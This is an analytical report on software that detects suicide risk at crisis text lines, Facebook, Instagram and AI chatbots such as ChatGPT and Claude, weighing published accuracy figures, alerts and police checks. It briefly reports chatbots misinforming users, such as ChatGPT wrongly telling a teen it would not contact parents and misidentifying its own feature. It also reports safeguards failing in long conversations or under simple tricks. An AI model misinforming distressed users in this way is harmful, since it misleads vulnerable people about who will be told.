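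Emergency dispatches are also hard to interpret. They followed just under 1% of conversations in *Everybody Hurts* and below 1% in the more recent article. *Everybody Hurts* gives both 26,300 calls to 911 and 30,500 rescues for the same period, without explaining the difference. If the ranking works, dispatches could fall because counsellors reach more people in time to calm them, or rise because counsellors find more people who have already begun an attempt. A dispatch can also do harm by ending a texter's anonymity. *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, which draws on interviews with 39 young adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts, reports that anonymity was one reason people used text services and that losing it was a possible source of vulnerability.

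The conversations themselves seem to help. Gould, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *Crisis text-line interventions*, report that nearly 90% of suicidal texters who answered a survey found the conversation helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal afterwards. But only 22.5% of texters responded, and the survey excluded people for whom the service had called emergency services. The study had no comparison group and did not examine waiting times, so it can't show whether having the same conversation 20 minutes sooner makes a difference. *Data Philosophy* states that "Shorter wait times mean lives saved". That is plausible for someone in immediate danger, but the service has not published evidence for it.

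Crisis Text Line could answer some of these questions with data it already collects. Counsellors rate every texter's risk after the conversation, whether or not the model flagged them, so the service could report how many unflagged texters were rated at imminent risk and how long they had waited. It could also compare texters who scored just above the threshold for a flag with those just below it. These two groups should be similar except in how long they wait, so any difference in how many leave the queue, need an emergency dispatch or feel less suicidal afterwards would be good evidence of the effect of a shorter wait. People who leave before anyone answers have no rating, so the service would have to judge their risk from their opening messages or contact them again.

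## Facebook's detection of suicidal posts

In 2017 Facebook began using software to scan posts and live videos for signs of suicidal thoughts, to find people who, unlike those in a crisis line's queue, had not asked for help. Users could already report a friend's post to the company's reviewers, who decided what to do about it, but friends reported many suicidal posts late or not at all. The company announced AI-assisted reporting that March in *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (2017). By November it was extending automatic detection beyond the United States, though not to the European Union.

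### From post to reviewer

Facebook (2018) explained how the software worked in an engineering post, though the details may be out of date, according to a note added in 2021. The engineers began with a list of keywords, which failed for much the same reason as Crisis Text Line's first list. People also use those words when they joke or complain, for instance about homework. So they trained classifiers on posts that friends had reported, using the reviewers' decisions as labels.

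Facebook had few suicidal posts to train its model on and a vast number of other posts. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the breakthrough was to narrow the negative examples to posts that friends had reported but reviewers had judged not to show a risk. Many of these were exaggerated complaints, such as those about homework, so they taught the model to distinguish such complaints from real risk, which it had been getting wrong.

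One classifier scores the text of the post by adding up weights for short runs of words. The weights are positive for runs that were more common in suicidal posts and negative for those more common in other posts. A second classifier scores the comments in the same way. A random forest, the method behind Vanderbilt's model, combines the two scores with details such as the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post. The engineers later added three neural networks, one of them trained on individual comments from posts that reviewers had considered for an in-person response. In the best version, text carried 80% of the weight.

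Friends' comments help show how urgent a post is. When reviewers saw imminent danger, friends had often asked where the person was or whether anyone had heard from them. On less urgent posts, they offered to talk. But the software has this signal only after friends comment, so it may work least well for isolated people, who are also the least likely to have a friend report them.

The model also leaves out the person's history. Kennedy and Ramirez report in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence* that Facebook decided for privacy reasons to use only features of the content, not of the user. The system mostly detects disclosures of suicidal thoughts, though critics usually call it suicide prediction.

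A post with a high enough score goes to a reviewer. Software also ranks the posts that users report, much as crisis lines rank their queues. Rosen says in *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* that reports marked as needing immediate attention reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. This is weak evidence that the ranking helps, because these were the most alarming reports and reviewers would probably have handled them faster anyway.

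If the reviewer thinks someone is at risk, Facebook shows that person a helpline number and suggests contacting a friend. If the danger looks imminent, a specialised team reviews the post again and may ask the emergency services for a wellness check. The call in the US usually goes to a local 911 centre, and Facebook uses AI to help locate the person, according to *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), an NPR story republished by MPR News.

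### The threshold

Facebook's engineers give no number for the threshold, writing only that a post goes to review if its score is "sufficiently high". They wanted to maximise recall (sensitivity) but also to send reviewers few false alarms, so that people in danger would not have to wait. To do both, they added more features to the model. That can reduce both missed cases and false alarms, but somebody still had to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra true case, and the engineers don't explain how this was decided. Cerebral's developers, by contrast, published the ratio they used.

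A person decides whether to call the emergency services, which is the decision that matters most for the user. Facebook has explained little about how that decision is made. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, note that the precise criteria reviewers use to confirm or reject a report are unpublished.

### Three counts of wellness checks

The company has published three counts of checks that began with automatic detection:

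| Date | Checks | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Over 100 | One month |
| September 2018 | Over 1,000 | Since the effort began in 2017 |
| November 2018 | 3,500 | One year |

Antigone Davis, then Facebook's head of safety, gave the third figure to NPR. According to NPR's story, it excludes checks prompted by users' reports. This figure is hard to reconcile with the second. A hundred checks a month would give about 1,000 by September 2018, but reaching 3,500 by mid-November would then have required about 2,500 more in ten weeks, over ten times the earlier rate. "Over 1,000" may have been a very cautious minimum, or the two figures may count different things. A New York Times article copied on News Sniffer quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the company had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people, which could also include cases that friends reported.

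Davis cited the rise as a sign of "how well the technology is working", but checks also increase if the company lowers its threshold, adds countries or hires more reviewers. Facebook would not say how many of the 3,500 cases were real emergencies. The count also leaves out people in danger whom the software missed, and it can't show whether the people it includes would have got help anyway from friends who were already commenting.

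Facebook's descriptions of the system omit four things outsiders would need to judge it: its positive predictive value (PPV), its misses, its results for different groups, and what happened after each check. Facebook could easily calculate a PPV, at least against its reviewers' judgement, because a reviewer looks at every flagged post. It could estimate misses by taking the posts that friends reported and reviewers confirmed, and counting how many the software had failed to flag. That estimate would still leave out posts that friends didn't report and the software didn't flag.

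Results by language would be especially useful. The engineers say they had much less training data for some languages than for others and relied on similarities between languages to compensate.

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* quotes a Facebook spokesperson who said the company usually doesn't learn the result of a check because first responders keep it confidential. Marks, the doctor and law professor who wrote the paper, concludes that the model may only be learning what users and moderators perceive as risk. Perceived risk is a reasonable standard for recognising a disclosure but a much weaker one for deciding whether to send the police, because reviewers can't get better at that decision if they never find out whether they were right.

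### What a check can do

Some mental health experts and police officials told the New York Times that Facebook's alerts had helped officers find and stop people who were clearly about to harm themselves. This is plausible, because a friend who sees a frightening post may live far away or not know the person's address, while the company can often work out a location. But such accounts can't show how often the alerts help.

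The evidence of harm has the same weakness. Advisory Board (2019), summarising the newspaper's investigation, describes a case in which police made a flagged user go to hospital for screening although she said she had no suicidal thoughts. This may not have been a false alarm, because many people who attempt suicide have denied such thoughts shortly before. Marks also collects cases in which police used force against people in distress. Those cases began with calls from the public, not with Facebook's software, so they show what can go wrong when police respond but not how often.

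*AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* cites a larger figure. Between 2015 and August 2020, US police killed 1,362 people who were experiencing mental health problems, 23% of all those they killed. The figure covers every kind of encounter, not just wellness checks, and nobody can calculate a risk per check from it without knowing how many encounters there were. It does show that sending armed officers carries a risk that they will kill the person, which a phone call or a helpline number does not.

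Marks adds that suicide risk is high just after admission to a psychiatric hospital and just after discharge, and that forced treatment may increase it. But people enter hospital because they are in crisis, so the timing alone does not show that admission raised the risk. The law is a further risk in some countries. When Marks was writing, attempting suicide in Singapore was punishable by up to a year in prison.

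*On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, James Toomey's reply to Marks, calls the case for regulating the algorithm like medicine "misguided and alarmist". Police responded to worrying posts before Facebook automated anything, so the fair comparison is with friends calling the police, not with having no police checks at all. Facebook's reviewers have more training than most friends but know far less about the person who posted.

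Calculating the net benefit of the police checks requires knowing how many of the people visited were in imminent danger, and that number is missing. If a check is worthwhile only when at least one in ten of the people visited is in imminent danger, the 3,500 checks did more good than harm if they reached more than 350 such people. The required share is higher where police are quicker to use force or the law punishes suicide attempts. It is far lower for showing someone a helpline number, and Marks recommends giving such mild responses priority over police visits.

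### Clinical research without the rules

In February 2019 the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous published the best-known criticism of the programme's secrecy, *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*. They argued that Facebook should meet the standards of clinical research, which, according to CBS News, include review by outside experts and informed consent. They also welcomed innovative approaches like Facebook's, according to Science Media Center Germany's *Ethische Aspekte bei Facebooks Suizid-Prävention*. Torous had earlier called the system "black box medicine" because outsiders could not tell what it was picking up or whether the response suited the risk.

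Marks is more critical, arguing in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that Facebook should do less of this monitoring because the risks are high and the benefits unclear. When nobody knows whether a programme helps, the choice between studying it properly and cutting it back depends largely on how much harm one expects in the meantime.

The privacy objection is that a hospital estimating a patient's suicide risk must follow US health privacy rules, while a social media company making such an estimate generally doesn't have to. Marks fears that companies could sell these estimates to insurers or advertisers. Facebook says it never uses them for advertising. Marks also suggests that the software may scan private messages for suicidal intent. However, Marks infers this from a remark by Zuckerberg about message scanning in general, and Facebook's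 own descriptions mention only posts, comments and live video.

European law is stricter about consent. Websites in the EU need specific consent before they collect sensitive data such as facts about mental health, and *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci et al., 2021) gives this as the reason Facebook's system does not operate there. The paper also reports that Facebook's users generally seem unaware of the detection.

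Marks also worries that people who fear a visit from the police will stop talking openly about suicide. They would then lose support from friends, and the software could not detect their risk, because it can only analyze what people write. If Celedonia and colleagues are right that few users know about the system, this effect is probably small so far. But users who don't know about the system have not meaningfully agreed to it, and telling them about it could make them less open. Marks recommends an easy way to opt out, which would reduce both problems, but the system would then miss some people in danger.

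Pawson, Muriello and colleagues (2018) gave Facebook's fullest defence slightly earlier, in *Ethics and artificial intelligence*. They argue that the company is in a unique position to help because it can connect a person in distress with friends. They present the design as a balance between competing values, with the decision to leave out features of the user as one compromise. Kennedy and Ramirez quote the paper's statement that suicide prevention organisations had urged Facebook to act. Halsband and Heinrichs observe that the paper refers repeatedly to advice from outside experts.

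Expert advice on a design is valuable, but it doesn't show how well the design works. The company's answer on effectiveness was the one Davis gave NPR, that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". This might justify keeping the weights of particular phrases secret, but it hardly applies to a PPV. Publishing a PPV would help nobody evade detection, and anyone who wants to hide suicidal thoughts from Facebook can avoid posting them. Marks proposes an independent committee to monitor safety and effectiveness, as in clinical trials. It could examine confidential data without publishing the details.

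### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar, a much simpler tool, had already failed over consent. It was a free Twitter plug-in from Samaritans, a UK helpline charity, which launched it on 29 October 2014, suspended it nine days later, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

People signed up to monitor accounts they followed. The software searched those accounts' tweets for keywords and phrases suggesting the writer was struggling, then emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and guidance on offering support. The aim was to give friends a second chance to see a tweet they had missed. The people being monitored were not notified or asked for their consent.

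Many objections came from Twitter users with experience of mental illness. They said the monitoring invaded their privacy, that people would censor themselves, and that bullies could use the alerts to learn when someone was vulnerable. BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that users also mocked the app's false alarms, and that the chairman of a data protection association believed the charity had released the app without properly assessing its effect on privacy. More than 1,200 people signed a petition against the app, according to Civil Society's *Data from controversial Samaritans app to be deleted*. Samaritans apologised and deleted the data.

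Facebook's system avoids Radar's worst flaw because its flags go to trained reviewers rather than to anyone who chooses to follow the account. But its flags can lead to police being sent to a user's home, which Radar's could not. Samaritans withdrew Radar because the people it was meant to protect objected, not because anyone had measured its accuracy or effects, so its failure is weak evidence about whether such detection can work. It suggests that people may reject monitoring by an organisation they otherwise trust if they learn of it only afterwards.

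### Current practice and alerts to parents

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, still uses the same basic process. Meta's *Suicide prevention* says software looks for worrying phrases and comments in posts and live video on Facebook and Instagram, and ranks users' reports. Reviewers then decide whether to offer resources or contact emergency services. Meta says it uses the technology to get people help "in many countries", which it doesn't name. It also says these checks have saved lives, but the page gives no count, accuracy figures or outcomes.

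The main change in 2026 is that Meta also alerts parents. Meta announced in *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) that Instagram would notify a parent if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. The alerts began in the US, UK, Australia and Canada and became available worldwide in August. They go only to families who have turned on parental supervision. Meta tells both parent and teenager about the alerts beforehand, whereas Samaritans did not tell the people Radar monitored.

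Meta is a little more open about this threshold than Facebook was about the first one. It analysed how people search on Instagram, consulted its advisory group on suicide and self-harm, and chose "a few searches within a short period of time". It accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary, and says that too many would make them less useful. It doesn't give the exact number of searches or estimate how many alerts will concern a teenager in danger. A search is also weaker evidence than a post, since the terms include the word "suicide", which a teenager might look up for a friend or for school. The benefit of an alert will depend heavily on the parent. Meta sends parents advice on how to begin the conversation, but a teenager who fears a parent's reaction may search somewhere else.

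In July 2026 Meta extended the alerts to conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI (Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*), and in October to searches on Facebook (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*). OpenAI has a similar alert that goes to a contact the user has chosen. Meta is also building ways to alert first responders when someone using Meta AI appears to be at imminent risk. Because nobody else sees a private chat, Meta will have to judge that risk without the comments from friends that its engineers used to tell emergencies from less urgent posts.

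## How ChatGPT and other chatbots detect and pass on suicide risk

Unlike Facebook's software, a chatbot takes part in the conversation it monitors. When someone tells ChatGPT that they want to die, OpenAI's systems have to recognise the disclosure, reply within seconds and decide whether anyone else should be told. They do this for far more people than any crisis line serves. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and OpenAI was claiming more than a billion by September.

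### From a message to an alert

ChatGPT relies mainly on the model that writes its replies to handle suicide risk. OpenAI trains this model to detect signs of suicidal thinking, refuse requests for harmful instructions, and suggest that the person contact a helpline, the emergency services or someone they trust. The app can also show a panel headed "Help is available" with a local crisis number (988 in the US).

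Warning signs are sometimes spread over several chats, so in May 2026 OpenAI announced "safety summaries". *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as short factual notes about earlier conversations that raised a serious concern. A model trained for the task writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. ChatGPT can then treat an ambiguous request more cautiously because of what the same user wrote in an earlier chat.

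Automated monitoring also looks for conversations serious enough to show to a human reviewer, who can approve an alert to someone the user knows. There are two kinds of alert:

| | Parent alert | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | September 2025 | May 2026 |
| Who can have it | Users aged 13 to 17 with a linked parent account | Adults who have named one other adult, who has accepted |
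| What it covers | Suicide, self-harm, violent activity and, since August 2026, eating disorders | Suicide |
| OpenAI's target | Alert in under one hour | Human review in under one hour |

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the process for adults. When the monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify their trusted contact, and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person themselves. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case. If they agree that it looks serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and asking them to check in. The message contains no details of the chat.

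ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert their trusted contact before any human has read the conversation. OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, says that if the user sees no warning, the conversation will not go to human review and the contact will not be notified. This is much more open than Facebook's early system or Samaritans Radar, and the warning may lead someone to call a friend. It also gives a user who wants to hide their thoughts a chance to do so. Users can remove their contact at any time, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether this would stop an alert already under review.

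Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reports that teenagers' messages also go to a human reviewer if they pose a serious safety risk. The alerts to parents initially concerned acute distress. According to a July 2026 note on OpenAI's *Nouveau : contrôles parentaux* (2025), OpenAI now also alerts parents if it bans their teenager's account for violent activity.

For an adult who has not named a contact, OpenAI has described no response beyond ChatGPT's reply and the helpline number. In its 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing the unique privacy of conversations with ChatGPT, although it did refer imminent threats to other people. Facebook's reviewers, by contrast, can ask for a wellness check in self-harm cases. OpenAI's policy avoids the dangers of a police visit, but it means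 that nobody may come when a user without a contact is in immediate danger.

### A setting few people come across

Trusted Contact works only if a user turns it on, so its benefit depends heavily on how many people know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), a reporter who already used ChatGPT checked with an editor and several other users, and none of them had ever received a notice about the feature. A colleague then opened a new account, and the sign-up process didn't mention it either.

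When the colleague asked about Trusted Contact directly, ChatGPT suggested it might belong to a different app. It corrected itself after the reporter insisted. The colleague had been talking to ChatGPT aloud, and OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations, which may explain the wrong answer. If so, people who prefer to speak about their distress lack both the feature and accurate information about it.

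OpenAI's spokesperson said that ChatGPT "may" suggest setting up a contact when a user seems suicidal and very distressed. That is a poor time to start, because no alert can be sent until the contact accepts an invitation, which they have a week to do. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the feature would ideally be offered to everyone before an emergency.

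Other specialists saw some promise in it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, thought the steps were simple but might be harder for someone very upset. In focus groups she and colleagues held earlier in the year, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts asked for something similar, a contact they could choose while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, so they may not want to name anyone. A clinician writing a safety plan can help the patient work through that reluctance and choose the right person, which a settings menu can't do.

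OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good", and in February it had described families' use of parental controls as "encouraging", but it gave no numbers for either. It doesn't appear to have published how many alerts it has sent, how many flags its reviewers reject, or how often a contact who received an alert found the person in danger.

Uptake probably matters more than any of these. Suppose 2% of adult users have an active contact, the monitoring flags 80% of those in danger, and reviewers approve 80% of those flags. Alerts would then go out for 1.3% of adult users in danger. Perfect monitoring and review would raise this only to 2%, while getting 20% of adult users to name a contact would raise it to about 13%.

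### Suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users

OpenAI's main figures on suicide risk are from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR calculated that this meant more than a million people a week. If the share has stayed the same, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million such people. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

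The first figure leaves out people who only hint at a plan, and people who have suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent. The second covers both cases, but it counts messages, so it can't be converted into a number of people.

Both also depend on a detector whose accuracy OpenAI has not disclosed. If the detector's output is used directly as the estimate, the true share is:

true share = flagged share × PPV ÷ sensitivity

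With a flagged share of 0.15%, a PPV of 50% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true share would be about 0.08%. With a PPV of 90% and a sensitivity of 50%, it would be 0.27%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to accept false positives to catch a useful share of such conversations, as with tests for rare diseases. It also warns in the post that small changes in method can shift the estimates a lot, but doesn't say whether it corrected the 0.15% for false positives or missed cases.

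A small team can't be reviewing everyone who discloses a plan to ChatGPT. At a rough figure of 1.5 million people a week, about 9,000 would need a review every hour. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need some 750 reviewers on duty day and night. If only 1% of those people had a linked parent or an active contact, seven or eight reviewers would be enough. If the feature becomes popular, OpenAI will have to hire many more reviewers, raise the threshold for a flag, or miss its one-hour target.

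### How often replies met OpenAI's standard

The same post reports that an updated version of GPT-5, then the default model, met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The previous version met it in 77%. An automated grader scored the replies against guidelines that OpenAI had written and checked with outside specialists.

OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to handle badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use, so applying the remaining 9% to the million or more people a week would be a mistake. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.1 explains that such tests are closer to a "worst case" and are typically very long conversations seeded with bad replies from earlier models.

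For real conversations, the company gave only a relative improvement, a 65% drop since August 2025 in the share of replies that fell short of its standard. That share could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and at this scale the difference between the two cases would be tens of thousands of people.

Clinicians also compared 630 replies about suicide and self-harm from the new model and the older GPT-4o. They found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model, but the starting rate was again not reported. Across all the mental health topics, pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and some of that agreement is due to chance. Two clinicians who each rejected half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each rejected a fifth at random would agree 68% of the time. The standard is therefore somewhat uncertain,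 and a model that scores 91% against one group's judgments might score noticeably lower against another's.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for the same two versions on a different test, also graded by language models. On conversations that express an intention to self-harm, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933. The main measure, which OpenAI calls "not_unsafe", is whether the reply avoids content that OpenAI's policies forbid, so a reply can pass and still miss what the person is saying.

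These models are no longer current, and the newer figures are harder to interpret. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that its work on context had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs were in separate chats, the gain was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. OpenAI gave no baseline for either figure, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

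OpenAI also had the safety summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Some summaries must therefore contain mistakes about earlier conversations, which could make ChatGPT too cautious with some users or not cautious enough with others. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including ones where the risk is apparent only from the context.

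These published scores measure only ChatGPT's replies. They don't cover the monitoring that decides whether a human reviewer sees the conversation, so parents can't use them to estimate how likely they are to get an alert.

### Testing the alerts to parents

The best independent evidence on alerts comes from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the work of a Common Sense research group, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch with more than 4,000 prompts and rated it an unacceptable risk for under-18s. The prompts covered many topics besides suicide. These are the results for parent alerts:

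| Test accounts | What the testers did | Alerts to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| One aged 13, before the launch | 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of them warranting a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| Another aged 13, after the launch | 450 prompts, 251 of them warranting a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
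| More than a dozen new accounts | One conversation each, lasting up to an hour, with explicit disclosures throughout | None |

Researchers used new accounts to pose as four fictional teenagers, of whom one was suicidal, one was self-harming and two had eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts warranted a crisis resource.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) led with the second row, but two alerts in 450 prompts is not a sensitivity of 0.4%, because nobody would want an alert for every message. The relevant measure is whether a teenager in crisis triggers at least one timely alert, and the second account did fairly well on it. Two alerts arrived on time, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about disordered eating. However, neither gave the time of the conversation,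 and no more arrived as the disclosures continued.

The new accounts are the main concern. OpenAI objected that alerts don't work until a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, because it first has to check that the adult is the right one. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, a spokesperson said most of the tests might have begun and ended before the controls were active. The institute found that some, but not all, of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, and it stands by its conclusion.

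It doesn't give the number of accounts in each group. If alerts were active on 13 accounts, a true alert rate of roughly 20% would leave about a 5% chance of getting none. If they were active on only six, a true rate of nearly 40% would leave the same chance. Either rate would be poor for disclosures this explicit, but getting no alerts from six accounts is weaker evidence of a broken system than getting none from 13.

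The institute infers that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations, not on how serious any one of them is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then discloses a crisis for the first time would be poorly protected. The inference is plausible but not established, because the two accounts that produced alerts were also on paid plans and had been linked for weeks, while the new ones were free, and any of those differences could be responsible. The test also can't show whether the software missed the disclosures or flagged them and a reviewer decided not to send an alert.

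A cleaner test would link a few dozen accounts, wait a day, give half of them an ordinary history of homework questions, and then make the same disclosure from each. OpenAI could run this test in a week and could also see at which step each case stopped.

A second nonprofit, the CCDH, which campaigns against online harms, got a similar result in November 2026. Its testers posed as children and found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The same question about how long the accounts had been linked applies here. The CCDH also judged 41% of the replies harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks to get round the safeguards. In the week before the report appeared, Oregon sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents about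 ChatGPT's safety.

The institute found that some AI mental health apps for teenagers led to faster alerts, with a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of a first disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users, who presumably expect a parent to be involved.

Many teenagers will have no alerts, because linking to a parent's account is the teenager's choice and they can undo it at any time. OpenAI also tries to detect under-18s who have registered as adults, but it switched none of the institute's test accounts to the teenage version. Testers had registered these accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts from them over seven days, in some cases stating that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged the age in its replies, but the protections did not turn on. In one conversation on a linked account, it stated that it would not contact the user's parents. A teenager who relied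 on that and later saw an alert go out might not confide in anyone again.

### Helpline numbers and follow-up questions

Most users have no linked parent or contact, so ChatGPT's reply is usually the only help it offers. Before and after the August launch, the institute used 13-year-olds' accounts to run the same 201 prompts, all of which warranted a crisis resource.

| Share of replies that | Before | After |
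|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any resource (a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a hotline, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Gave any resource, suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 88% |

The share of replies to depression prompts that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. Clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, and in some areas better than before, so the problem was mainly that fewer replies told the user where to get urgent help. About one in eight replies to the suicide and self-harm prompts gave no resource.

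The launch may not be the cause, because the two rounds of testing were weeks apart, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between, and the institute did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies.

ChatGPT also included a crisis resource in 27 of its replies to 30 prompts about ADHD, though the psychiatrists judged that none of the prompts warranted one. A referral to a doctor is reasonable for someone asking about ADHD. The institute worries that users who keep seeing referrals might develop something like alert fatigue.

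ChatGPT asked far fewer questions after the launch, which is the change most relevant to triage. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often about whether the person was safe at that moment, but afterwards only 13% did. If ChatGPT doesn't ask about intent and timing, as crisis counsellors do, its monitoring can use only what the user volunteers, which may be too little for a reviewer to judge the danger.

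### Claude, Gemini and specialised chatbots

Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has a classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and displays a banner with helplines. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. An older model, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately in 56% of the longer conversations. Anthropic has since replaced both models. Like OpenAI's scores, these figures come from the company's own tests of replies.

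The gap between single messages and long conversations also appeared in independent testing. In November 2025 Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's Gemini, using teenagers' accounts where it could. The models often replied appropriately to clear prompts in brief exchanges, but in longer ones their safeguards weakened and they missed hints scattered through the conversation (Common Sense Media, 2025). Teenagers are more likely to disclose distress gradually than in one unmistakable sentence, so a high score on single messages is weak evidence that a chatbot will detect their distress.

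Ryan McBain of RAND and colleagues compared chatbots directly with clinicians in 2025. Thirteen clinicians graded 30 questions about suicide on five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions at the highest level, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. At the levels in between, there was little relation between the clinicians' grading and whether the chatbots answered. The krisenchat model also performed poorly on finer distinctions of risk. McBain's team tested 2024 versions of the chatbots with single messages that gave no personal history, so the result is weak evidence of how current models respond in a real conversation.

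Chatbots sold for mental health did no better in a 2025 test by Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues. The researchers sent 29 of them a series of messages, based on the C-SSRS, that indicated increasing risk. They rated about half of the chatbots marginal, the rest inadequate, and none adequate. Many failed to give usable emergency contact details. Adding a helpline number is easy, so this failure probably reflected a lack of care more than technical limits.

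In early 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's version for medical questions, showed its crisis banner less reliably when a patient with suicidal thoughts had a specific method in mind than when they did not. Any clinician would treat the patient with a method in mind as more urgent. The researchers used written cases, and OpenAI may have fixed the problem since. Average scores can hide such a reversal, and testers would find it only by varying one detail of a case at a time.

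### State laws and the FDA

New York and California were the first US states to require crisis protocols for AI companions, meaning chatbots that can sustain something like a relationship with the user. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek fines from operators that don't comply.

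California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. It too bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without such a protocol, and it requires them to publish the details. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. Whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion is debatable, because the definition depends on whether the system can meet a user's social needs.

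A yearly count of referrals will have the same weakness as Facebook's count of wellness checks, since it could rise just because a chatbot starts offering helplines to people asking about ADHD. The state could learn much more by also asking for a sample of conversations in which the chatbot made no referral, with clinicians' ratings, to estimate how many cases were missed. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it sets no minimum accuracy.

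The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, has a narrower role. In November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed therapy products built on generative AI. The committee's main concerns included how these products detect suicidal thoughts and how they hand patients over to a human. The FDA could require evidence on both before authorising such a product. But its authority covers software intended to diagnose or treat a condition, and companies don't offer general chatbots for that purpose, even though many people use them that way.

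OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The referrals in the title concerned possible violence against others, and OpenAI did not say how many were justified. The reports will cover violence prevention and "other community safety issues", but OpenAI has not committed to including particular figures. It could include the number of Trusted Contact and parent alerts, the share of flags its reviewers rejected and the time each alert took, all of which it presumably already records.

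## Which findings carry over to chatbots

AI companies publish little about their detectors, so most expectations about chatbot alerts come from experience with older tools. Some of that experience carries over poorly. Hospital models, for example, have low accuracy mostly because of a problem that chatbots can largely avoid.

### Detecting disclosures and predicting attempts

Models built on health records have low PPVs because they predict a rare event from facts only loosely related to it. A chatbot's detector mostly has to recognise disclosures, which is easier because the evidence is usually in the text.

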